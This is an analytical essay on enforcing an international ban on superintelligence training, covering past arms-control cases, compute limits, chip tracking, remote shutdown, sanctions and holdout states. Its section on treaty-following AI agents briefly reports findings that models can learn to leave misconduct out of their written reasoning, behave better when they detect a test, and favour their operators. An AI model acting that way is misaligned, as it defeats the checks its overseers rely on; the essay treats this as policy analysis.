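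The Syrian strike still looks like a success. Syria depended on one reactor, built with North Korean help, and no evidence has emerged that it built another. Iran, by contrast, had many sites, thousands of trained people and a stock of enriched uranium. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes may halt a programme temporarily, but states with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying their efforts. Attacks can also drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. The nuclear analyst David Albright told Reuters that Israel's killing of Iranian scientists had made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. He argued that although bombs can't destroy knowledge, killing scientists can destroy practical know-how.

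A state with a few imported AI chips would resemble Syria in 2007, because it could not easily replace a bombed data centre. The United States and China are more like Iran because they have many sites and experts. Trained models are also much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

### What separated success from failure?

The six cases took very different amounts of time.

| Case | What was forbidden | Detection | How long the response took | What others did | Did it stop? |
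|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar | Early-warning radar far inland | US satellites, 1983 | 5 years until the US withheld a new treaty | Diplomacy, then the linkage to a new treaty | Yes, demolition from 1990 |
| Libya | Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | Intelligence on the Khan network | 2 months from the ship's seizure to renunciation | Secret talks, seizure, sanctions relief | Nuclear work yes; some chemical shells hidden |
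| Iraq | Secret nuclear weapons programme | UN inspectors, 1991 | None, as sanctions were already in force | Inspections, sanctions, bombing, invasion | Yes, in 1991 |
| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium, later nuclear weapons | IAEA samples, 1992 | 2 years until the 1994 deal; over 3 years from exit to UN sanctions | Aid, then sanctions | Plutonium frozen 1994–2002, then an arsenal |
| Syria | Use of chemical weapons | Ghouta attack, 2013 | 24 days until the deal; 3 years from the first chlorine attacks to US strikes | Threat of force, removal of chemicals, strikes | Partly, with renewed use |
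| Iran | Undeclared nuclear work, later excess enrichment | Exiled opposition, 2002; later breaches were open | 4 years until UN sanctions; 6 years from breaking the 2015 limits to the strikes | Sanctions, a deal, strikes, war | Limited until 2019; now unknown |

Even the Syrian deal took 24 days to reach, about ten times the 56 hours in which 10,000 H100 chips could hit the MIRI limit. The other responses were far slower, except in the cases of Libya, whose renunciation came after months of secret talks, and Iraq, where the response followed a war that had begun for other reasons.

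Four features of the cases might explain the outcomes: the violator's military power, whether a permanent member of the Security Council protected it, how close it was to completing the forbidden capability, and whether it was offered something in return for complying.

| Case | Military power | Veto or protector | Capability when caught | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar | Superpower | Its own veto | Unfinished | A new arms treaty |
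| Libya | Weak | None | Years away | Sanctions relief and normal relations |
| Iraq, 1991 | Defeated | None at first | Unfinished | Sanctions relief, later in doubt |
| North Korea | Weaker than the US but able to devastate Seoul | China, later Russia too | Perhaps enough plutonium for a bomb or two | Fuel oil and power reactors |
| Syria | Weak | Russia | Complete | No American strike |
| Iran | Weaker than its attackers | Russia and China at times | No bomb | Sanctions relief |

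A state's military power is a poor predictor of whether it complied. The Soviet Union, by far the strongest of the six, conceded without a fight, while Syria, one of the weakest, went back to using chemical weapons. Power has more influence on which tools an enforcer dares to use. The United States held back from bombing North Korea in 1994 because of the risk to Seoul, but it has bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran. Of those three, only Iraq completely stopped the forbidden activity, and it did so under a ceasefire that followed a ground war.

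Whether a state had a protector fits the record better. Libya had none in 2003, and neither did Iraq in 1991. Syria, North Korea and Iran could each count on at least one permanent member of the UN Security Council to block or soften penalties for much of the time. But protectors have also helped with enforcement. Russia brokered the agreement that removed most of Syria's chemical weapons stockpile, and it joined China in voting for several rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010.

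Iran is also a rare case in which no country could veto the return of sanctions. Under the 2015 deal, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not stop the Europeans from restoring them. An AI treaty could copy this rule, which would remove the veto that the MIRI draft gives the United States and China over penalties. But the rule only restores sanctions formally. Russia and China rejected the restoration as invalid, and Iran reduced its cooperation with inspectors.

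How far the violation has progressed seems to matter more. The Soviet Union gave up an unfinished radar and Libya gave up a program that was years from producing a bomb, so neither lost anything it could already use. North Korea may already have had enough plutonium for a weapon when inspectors caught it, and it never clearly gave that plutonium up. Syria is the main exception, since it surrendered most of a working arsenal, but that loss was easier to accept because it kept some sarin and could easily buy chlorine. An AI violator caught early in a training run might likewise comply more readily than one with a finished model, which would be valuable and easy to hide.

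Every violator that agreed to stop or limit its activity was offered something in return. Even in Syria's case, the United States called off its planned air strikes. Threats and penalties gave violators a reason to want a deal, but each deal also needed terms they could accept. In the 1990s, by contrast, American officials said that sanctions on Iraq might stay as long as Saddam Hussein remained in power, which gave him less reason to cooperate.

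Offers may look more effective than they were, because governments mostly make them to states that seem ready to settle. The promises also have to be kept. North Korea never got the reactors it was promised, the United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance, and NATO aircraft helped overthrow Gaddafi eight years after he disarmed. North Korea has publicly cited Libya as a reason to keep its weapons. This is the commitment problem Fearon described, and it affects the enforcing side too. A government asked to shut down its most advanced AI project would want to know what would stop the others from breaking their promises afterward.

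### The violations that never happened

Six cases are too few to show which of these explanations is right. If we count each of the four features as either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and at least ten have no example. Several of the features also tend to occur together. Libya, for instance, was weak, unprotected and far from building a bomb, and it received a generous offer.

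The result also depends on when the cases are judged. North Korea looked like a success in 2000, Syria in June 2014, and Iran in 2017.

The largest gap in the evidence is the missing record of states that never broke the rules because they feared the response. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to cheat, the threat of enforcement deters 90 of them, and enforcement stops three of the ten that go ahead. A historian studying the ten violators would find that enforcement failed 70% of the time, although 93 of the 100 governments ended up without the forbidden weapon. The true numbers are unknown, and many governments without nuclear weapons never wanted them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* partly addresses this problem for military strikes by including cases in which states considered bombing nuclear facilities but did not. It still leaves out governments that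 gave up on a weapon before anyone considered attacking them.

Violations that were never discovered are missing from the record too. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of a 1972 ban until defectors exposed it, as Wasil and colleagues note. Small disputes that end quietly rarely become famous either. The United States and Russia settled their disagreements over START I through diplomacy and a joint commission. The famous cases therefore probably understate how often enforcement works against minor breaches and hesitant governments. They are a better guide to determined violators, who are also the most likely to defy a ban on superintelligence.

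## Can technical controls block a violation before anyone has to respond?

A forbidden training run could finish in less than the 24 days it took to reach the Syrian deal. Whether governments can stop it depends on a timing condition:

time to detect + time to judge + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

Technical controls can lengthen a violator's breakout time by keeping chips away from it, and can shorten the time to act by providing a switch that turns chips off. Some controls could remove the need to judge whether a violation occurred and decide how to respond, because the chips would stop working unless somebody approved their continued use.

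### How long a forbidden run takes

The length of a training run follows from a simple formula:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation).

Chips run below their rated speed because they spend some of their time waiting for data, and utilisation is the share of that speed they achieve in practice. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them at 40% utilisation perform about 6.4 × 10^15. At that rate, they need about 160 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table gives the time for larger clusters and other totals.

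| H100 chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These figures are why the MIRI draft lets nobody keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues assumed faster training, with less precise arithmetic and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Owners of small clusters could therefore do modest work without supervision, but a forbidden run would take them long enough for someone to notice and respond. The drafters also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and they thought a lower cap would be even harder to enforce.

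The cap gives less protection against someone who starts with an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models. Sixteen chips would reach that limit in six months at 40% utilisation, or in about ten weeks under the drafters' assumptions.

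A developer can cross the threshold without building superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the proposed limit and is not superintelligent. Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take, and the drafters deliberately set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous. If the dangerous level were 10^26 FLOP, a violator with 10,000 chips would break the rule on the third day but need another nine months to reach that level. Governments could use those months to respond.

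Better algorithms would shrink this margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in slightly less than four years, 16 chips could do in a month what takes 1,000 chips a month today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods as well as training itself.

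### Keeping chips within reach

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide chip control into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure all new chips go to those sites, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to monitored sites.

New chips are the easiest to control now, because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and members could halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier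 chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

Scher and colleagues would be stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips, because a factory could keep supplying a country long after it left the agreement, while a chip is useful for only a few years. Members could normally sell each other chips, but every transfer of equipment would need the consensus of the US–China council. The council could also cap annual AI chip production so that no member could stockpile chips before leaving.

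Supply controls are weakest against China, one of the two countries that matter most, because it is developing its own chip industry. Even against a holdout that needs to import chips, they work slowly, because the chips it has already installed keep running.

Controlling installed chips requires knowing where they are. Under the draft, members would have 120 days to register their large clusters and gather them in declared sites. Inspectors would monitor the sites using cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. If the operator had to turn the chips off because these checks were inconclusive, inspectors would verify that the chips stayed off.

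Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be enough, because in the worst case the operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. That should work against a company whose government wants the run stopped. But a government that wants the run to continue can keep others away from the switch, which is on its territory and under its guard.

### Who holds the switch?

The MIRI draft provides for hardware that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. But the United States and China could each veto an order to disable its own chips, whether the order came from the council or from the technical body. The draft's fastest procedure lets the head of the technical body tighten the training limits for 30 days without waiting for the council, but it doesn't turn any chips off.

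One way around the veto is to let many governments share the power to shut down chips. An international body could hold most of the world's advanced chips at a few sites, and a minority of its members, perhaps 30%, could shut any site down remotely. In a body of 100 states, an accused power would then need at least 70 others to decline to vote for a shutdown, which would be much harder than casting a veto. But 30 states with no AI industry could also shut down everyone else's to win concessions on an unrelated issue. The United States and China would have little reason to accept that risk. A collective shutdown system might also fail if a state seized the chips on its territory, and the other members would then have to consider military strikes.

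A remote off-switch works only if its signal reaches the chip, so an operator may be able to block it by disconnecting the site. Licensing avoids this by making the chip stop by default. Software built into the chip checks for a digital licence that covers a limited amount of use. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until the issuer provides a new one, so disconnecting the site doesn't keep it running.

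Licensing could also let either country enforce the treaty with a veto. If Washington and Beijing both had to sign every license renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. UN sanctions on Iran returned through a similar mechanism: once a party to the nuclear deal reported a violation, the sanctions came back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

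However, the licences would have to be very short. 100,000 chips with a 30-day licence could pass 10^26 FLOP before it expired, even if every foreign government knew about the run from the first day. To keep the same cluster below 10^24 FLOP, the licence would have to expire within seven hours. A country's ordinary AI services would then need a rival to sign a new licence several times a day. Few governments would accept this, and any that did would have a strong motive to develop chips without the licence check.

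The hardware is not ready either. In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that good on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready in months. Scher and colleagues relied on that estimate in their late 2025 treaty draft. They knew of no significant progress since then and still expected development to take two to five more years. They hope that adding the controls to existing chips would take another one to two years, provided someone was already tracking those chips.

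That estimate assumes a state that tampers with chips in secret and would suffer serious consequences if caught. A government that has openly left the agreement can assign its best engineers to the chips without hiding the work, so the controls would have to withstand a much more determined attack. The controls might still be worth having even if they only delayed that government. If 100,000 chips were unusable for the six months it took engineers to defeat the lock, the other states would have that long to respond instead of seven hours.

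### When the host keeps the chips

If a government expels the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002, and keeps its chips, everyone will know almost immediately. But the inspectors will no longer be able to check what the chips are doing, and the government will control the power supply. Because the chips were gathered in declared sites, the government will also have large clusters ready to use.

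Scher and colleagues point out that other states can more easily disable chips that are gathered in a few known places. But without a working remote switch, those states would have to use sabotage or a military strike, which built-in controls were supposed to make unnecessary.

The drafters rejected dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, though they estimated that doing so would lengthen the breakout time to perhaps a decade or more. Even a response that took nine years, as the one to Russia's INF violation did, might then come in time.

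Dismantling some of the chips would add little delay, because halving their number only doubles the training time. To stretch a 29-day run to ten years, a country would have to give up more than 99% of its chips, keeping about 800 out of 100,000. A treaty could reach that level gradually, without destroying any chips, by holding production well below the rate at which they wear out. But the draft's proposed production cap would allow replacement and modest growth, so the breakout time would stay short.

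### The chips nobody has counted

None of these controls work on hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten looked for each type of measure's "enforcement breaking point", the project size at which it stops working. They concluded that as forbidden projects get smaller, the search for hidden computing power fails first. Tracking new chips and supervising known sites become more expensive but do not suddenly stop working.

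Koopmanschap and Barten use numbers from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch surveyed only large data centres and located 15% of the total.

Satellite images can reveal most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more buildings to check. The 10,000 figure depends on a single study, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also caution that if a state hid its chips, nobody could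 completely rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 of them.

Ten thousand chips would be about 0.05% of the world's stock, so an inventory that was 99.95% complete could still miss enough chips to break the MIRI limit in three days. A higher limit would be much easier to enforce. *A Narrow Path*, another of the eight proposals, bans training runs above 10^27 FLOP, which the same 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach. But that limit would allow runs up to a thousand times larger than the MIRI draft does, and some of those might be dangerous.

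If inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock would be largest when the agreement began and would then wear out. But better algorithms would let the remaining chips do more. Suppose that each year the hidden chips lost a fifth of their capacity and the computing needed for a given result fell to a third. What the remaining chips could achieve would still grow 2.4-fold a year. It would therefore shrink over time only if the ban on research largely held.

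The conclusion that hidden capacity is the first point of failure applies to secret violations. A government that breaks the rules openly does not need hidden chips because it can use the ones in its monitored sites, so the supervision of those sites would fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how governments respond after detection, or how the United States and China would check that each was enforcing the rules at home.

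### AI agents that refuse to help

States could also build treaty compliance into the AI systems they use. AI agents carry out long tasks on their own after receiving an instruction. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy agents that obey orders except where obeying would breach a particular treaty. A government planning a forbidden training run might want agents to write the code or manage the experiments. If they refused, the project would be slower and more difficult, even if no other state had detected it.

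Before acting, such an agent would check whether its goal, or any step towards it, might conflict with the treaty. It would find the relevant clauses and compare plausible readings of them. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body set up by the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance was higher than the parties had agreed to accept.

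Such controls would be useful because governments that replace officials and engineers with AI may lose people who would have refused an illegal order or reported it. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Obedient agents would also be less likely than human staff to tell the press or a foreign inspector about a violation.

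The agents' legal judgement is not yet dependable. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock international court for law students. The arguments received average to superior scores, but the judges found their legal analysis weak. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change a model's answer. A government could exploit this by rewording a refused request and trying again. If an agent wrongly approved a forbidden task 1% of the time, and each attempt was independent, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one approval.

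Agents may also favour the government they work for. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to tell users what they want to hear. An agent trained this way might interpret the treaty implausibly, or assume unlikely facts that make an order look legal. Two countries' agents could then reach opposite conclusions about the same clause.

Reading an agent's written reasoning may not expose the problem. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. But the models did not use that method to reach their own answers. Other research has found that penalising a model for openly planning misconduct can teach it to leave the plan out of its written reasoning. Some models also behave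 better when they detect a test.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties could test one another's agents until they were satisfied with the decisions, even without understanding exactly how the agents reason. This would establish only how the tested versions behaved during the tests, and a government could later retrain the agents or use different ones. To rule that out, foreign inspectors would need to check which models were running inside its ministries and data centres. That would be a serious drawback, because one of the proposal's main attractions is that it should require less intrusive inspection.

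The parties would also have to decide which agents the treaty covers. If it applied only to certain departments, a government could give the forbidden work to another department. The proposal focuses on agents used by states and leaves out those used by private companies, although companies do much of the frontier development. An agent might conclude that the treaty does not bind it, since it is not a state and did not sign it. The parties could close that loophole by naming the covered agents in the text.

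Treaty-following agents would be most useful against violations that a country's leaders had not ordered. They might stop a military unit or a ministry from quietly breaking the rules, or avoid taking a harmful shortcut that nobody had asked for. But a leader who had decided to break the treaty could order engineers to replace these agents with ones that obeyed.

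## What pressure short of force works on states that cheat or refuse to join?

A leader who has ordered engineers to get around the technical controls will stop only if other governments change the leader's mind or take away what the project needs. Short of force, those governments can cut off trade, money, chips or skilled people, and they can offer something in return for stopping.

These measures affect a cheater and a holdout differently. A cheater can lose the benefits of membership, and its broken promise makes it easier to recruit other countries for sanctions. A holdout has no such benefits to lose, and the treaty gives it a reason to stay out, because it has fewer competitors for customers, researchers and the lead in AI if everyone else stops training frontier models. Holdouts also make membership less attractive to others. MIRI, in a post about countries outside its proposed agreement,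 expects companies to lobby against joining if foreign rivals could undercut them. It also warns that members may start racing too if they doubt that anyone can stop a holdout.

### How often do sanctions work?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. It covers 174 cases, from the blockade of Germany in the First World War to 2000, with some divided by target, aim or phase to give 204 observations. The researchers scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted, and again for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so both scores had to be at least 3. A case in which a government achieved its aim completely (4) but sanctions made only a minor contribution (2) scored 8 and counted as a failure.

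By this standard, sanctions succeeded 34% of the time. The overall rate was the same in the 1990 edition, which covered fewer cases, but the rates for particular aims changed considerably between the two editions.

| Aim of the sanctions | Success rate, 1990 edition | Success rate, 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 33% | 51% |
| Destabilising or changing a government | 52% | 31% |
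| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 33% | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military potential | 20% | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 25% | 30% |
| All cases | 34% | 34% |

Giving up a superintelligence project would probably count as a major policy change, but the 30% in that row is only a rough guide because the figures vary so much.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 cases that the 1990 edition counted as successes and kept only five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession came after the sanctions or the threat of them, and no other explanation was more credible. In his view, force or the threat of it decided 18 of the 40 cases. He credits guerrilla war, rather than 14 years of sanctions, with ending white minority rule in Rhodesia. In eight other cases the target made no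 meaningful concession, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear.

Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of about 4%. Counting the 18 cases that involved force as successes would raise it to 20%, so more than half of the disagreement is about whether to credit sanctions when governments also use force. Pape's approach suits the question of what sanctions can do alone. But he checked only the successes, not whether the original study had wrongly marked other cases as failures, so his corrections could only lower the rate. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, debated him in *International Security*, where Pape's side appeared as *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

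*When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the academic consensus on sanctions' success rate at about 40%, but this counts any "meaningful behavioral change" by the target as success. Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, warns that the cases vary widely, that the data rest on judgement, and that the study's 12 political and economic variables leave much unexplained. None of these percentages should be read as the odds of stopping an AI project.

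Pape argues that sanctions often fail because nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, modern governments find substitutes for what they can't import, and unpopular rulers shift the pain onto their opponents. Hufbauer and colleagues also blame the countries imposing the sanctions, which often have other interests at stake. The United States, for instance, passed a law in 1996 to punish foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, then waived the penalties for European firms.

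Sanctions are also slow. Hufbauer and Schott told Congress in December 1990 that sanctions would probably drive Iraq out of Kuwait but would take one to two years. A violator with 10,000 H100 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months.

### Threats that never become sanctions

A government that expects to eventually give in to sanctions does better to give in when it is first threatened, so the targets that end up under sanctions tend to be the most stubborn. Suppose governments threaten 100 targets with sanctions and 40 concede at once. The governments then impose sanctions on the other 60, and 20 of those concede. A study that counted only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 33%, although economic pressure worked in 60% of cases.

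Researchers have since built a dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, that covers more than 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that nobody carried out. Studies of such cases have found that the threat alone often succeeds. But many of these threats concern trade, and governments give up tariffs more readily than weapons.

Two nuclear cases from the 1970s are closer to AI. In 1975 the United States and Canada pressed South Korea to drop its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, and it did, at no measurable economic cost. A year later, under similar pressure from the United States, Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Pape counts this case as a failure because Taiwan carried on. Both governments depended on American protection, which fits the claim in The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* that sanctions tend to work better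 against allies than adversaries.

An AI coalition would therefore do well to announce specific penalties before a state starts a forbidden project, while changing course is still cheap.

### How treaties have drawn in outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to attract members. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. Later they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing goods from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could not take over the business that members were giving up, and it risked losing its own suppliers. Members could exempt a non-member that showed it was keeping to the limits. In 1990 the members also agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China and India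 joined within about two years. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

A similar ban could work against a country that stays out of an AI treaty to sell AI services. It would do less against a government that wants superintelligence for military power, because that government does not need foreign customers. Industry was also developing affordable substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals. As a substitute for superintelligence, today's AI could provide some of the economic benefits a government hoped for, but not a decisive lead over its rivals.

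The economist William Nordhaus modelled a broader trade penalty in a 2015 paper on climate clubs. Club members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. A country joins if it would lose more from the tariff than from cutting its emissions. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested tariffs of up to 10% with carbon prices between $12.50 and $100 a tonne. Without a tariff, no club that made deep cuts was stable. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100, even a 10% tariff left many outside.

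The same comparison applies to AI. A country that would lose $10 billion a year from a club's tariff would join if it valued unrestricted AI development at less than that. A tariff might therefore persuade a government that mainly wanted revenue from AI, but probably not one that hoped to dominate its rivals. Nordhaus also proposed changing trade law to forbid outsiders from retaliating against the tariff. A large economy outside an AI treaty would be unlikely to accept such a rule.

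### What MIRI offers and threatens

Article I of the MIRI draft allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A state that refused to join would thus face a ban it had never accepted, backed by the threat of protective action.

MIRI would prefer to persuade outsiders to join. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and cover part of their costs, and the founders would do much of the expensive early work of monitoring. Members would refuse to sell AI chips, chipmaking equipment and some raw materials to countries that stayed out, and would ban imports of their AI services. They could then add sanctions and visa bans.

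One of the strongest penalties, though it gets little attention, is restricting outsiders' access to advanced chips other than AI chips. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, every sale of these chips to an outsider would need approval from the coalition's technical body. The category is broad enough to include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The draft presumes that the body will refuse sales of AI chips but makes no such presumption for these other chips, so the coalition could tighten or relax the pressure. Blocking all these sales would hurt an outsider's whole economy, and members' exporters would object.

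The draft is less strict about rented computing. Outsiders could still use chips in member countries over the internet, under supervision, so they would get one of the main benefits of membership without joining. The drafters say members could end this access if necessary. Ending it would make membership more valuable but also give outsiders a stronger reason to build their own data centres.

Unlike most sanctions, chip denial can work even if the target never changes its mind. Pape calls this kind of measure a strategic embargo and excludes it from his count because it aims to weaken an opponent, whether or not the opponent makes concessions. The success of chip denial depends on how much computing power the holdout can obtain. But the coalition would also offer chips as a reward for joining, and if a new member then cheated, the coalition could not withhold the chips it had already delivered.

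### A small state and the researchers it could attract

MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring would cost a lot relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity. Cost-sharing addresses this. Remote access to computing would be a better reward than chips, since the coalition could cut it off within minutes if a country broke the rules.

A small state with 1,000 H100s is unlikely to build a frontier model soon on its own. It would be more dangerous as a refuge for researchers from elsewhere, including some secretly sent by a member government. In another post, MIRI cites early research in which about two-thirds of the AI innovations studied needed less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test. Chip denial alone would therefore still allow much algorithmic research.

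MIRI proposes that members forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved to a holdout to continue such work would risk arrest, and governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states. Members would also offer former AI developers paid work on safer research, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

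The number of people involved is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and a MIRI researcher guesses that algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 people stopped. But if so few people matter this much, a holdout state could gain a lot by recruiting a few dozen of them. It could offer them citizenship, and the threat of arrest would do little to deter those who never intend to return. Researchers might also leave before the treaty took effect, and democracies would find it hard to stop them. Paying researchers well to do other work looks more promising than restricting their travel. However, controls on people will matter less as AI systems do more of the research.

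### A middle power with many chips

An embargo may come too late if a country already has large data centres. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H100. A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, long before trade sanctions were likely to change its policy.

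MIRI calls it vital that countries with many chips join. It expects economic incentives to persuade most of them, because they depend heavily on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. That seems reasonable if both powers are in the coalition, because a holdout would then have no other large supplier of AI chips. If either power stayed out, it could sell chips to the holdout and protect it from sanctions, as Russia and China have at times protected Iran.

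The coalition would have the most influence before it delivered the chips. Exporters could make membership and inspections a condition of sale, even before the full treaty took effect.

### When the holdout can hit back

The United States and China used economic retaliation against each other in 2025. That April, two days after Donald Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and magnets made from them. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and some carmakers soon had to pause production because they could not get magnets. The same month, the United States restricted sales to China of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. In July the United States said it would allow the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to an agreement with China on magnets.

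A second round began late that September, when the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced controls that reached even some foreign-made goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. Exports for use in advanced chips or AI with possible military uses would need case-by-case approval. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each government agreed to suspend its latest controls for a year. In January 2026 the United States began considering case-by-case licences for sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.

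Much of this was what Pape would call a trade war, since both governments were largely seeking better terms of trade. Neither demanded that the other stop building advanced AI, so the episode can't show how China would respond to such a demand. Still, retaliation can evidently make a security measure negotiable. A coalition that restored chip sales to a violator in return for magnets would be supplying the project it was trying to stop.

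Members could prepare by stockpiling rare earths and building their own refineries, but new supply chains take years to set up. They would also have to share the losses, because a holdout could otherwise retaliate against the most vulnerable member and split the coalition.

The United States would be at least as hard to pressure if it were the holdout. In theory the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold their parts of the chip supply chain, but they rely on American military support and would be reluctant to risk it.

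### Would any state that understood the danger refuse?

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this problem would largely disappear if leaders understood what superintelligence would do. If it would kill everyone, nobody could gain by building it first, and every government would want to join a ban and help enforce it. In this view, people who expect a country to refuse are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction.

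Many leaders may see it in roughly those terms. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They consider this far too high to accept and think it should be enough to justify a halt, but the government in Katzke and Futerman's example goes ahead despite a 10% chance of losing control. For every government to join out of fear alone, leaders would have to believe that building it was far more dangerous than that and would almost certainly kill them.

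*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* also points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to die. But an AI treaty would have to stop states from building superintelligence, and heavy sanctions did not stop North Korea from building its weapons.

The same page says that some leaders might not be convinced. An alliance of major powers that feared for their own survival would probably deter most of them, it says, but military force might be needed against a state that pressed ahead. MIRI expects such an alliance to give any country that refused monitoring an ultimatum, threatening to destroy its AI infrastructure even if that country might retaliate militarily.

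## Can a government stop a company that breaks the limits?

A government can stop a company on its own territory much more easily than it can stop another country, because threatening another country's data centres risks a war. It can get a court order, send police to the building, have the power cut, freeze the company's accounts and prosecute its managers. The size of the enforcement gap in this case depends mostly on whether the government wants to act and whether its laws let it.

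Domestic laws for stopping a company that breaks the limits are limited in scope. Miotti, writing in Persuasion, wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and also seek an international agreement. Without such a prohibition, officials have to use laws written for other purposes.

### What regulators can order

The European Commission has some of the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Article 91 lets it request documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model. *Article 93* lets it request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

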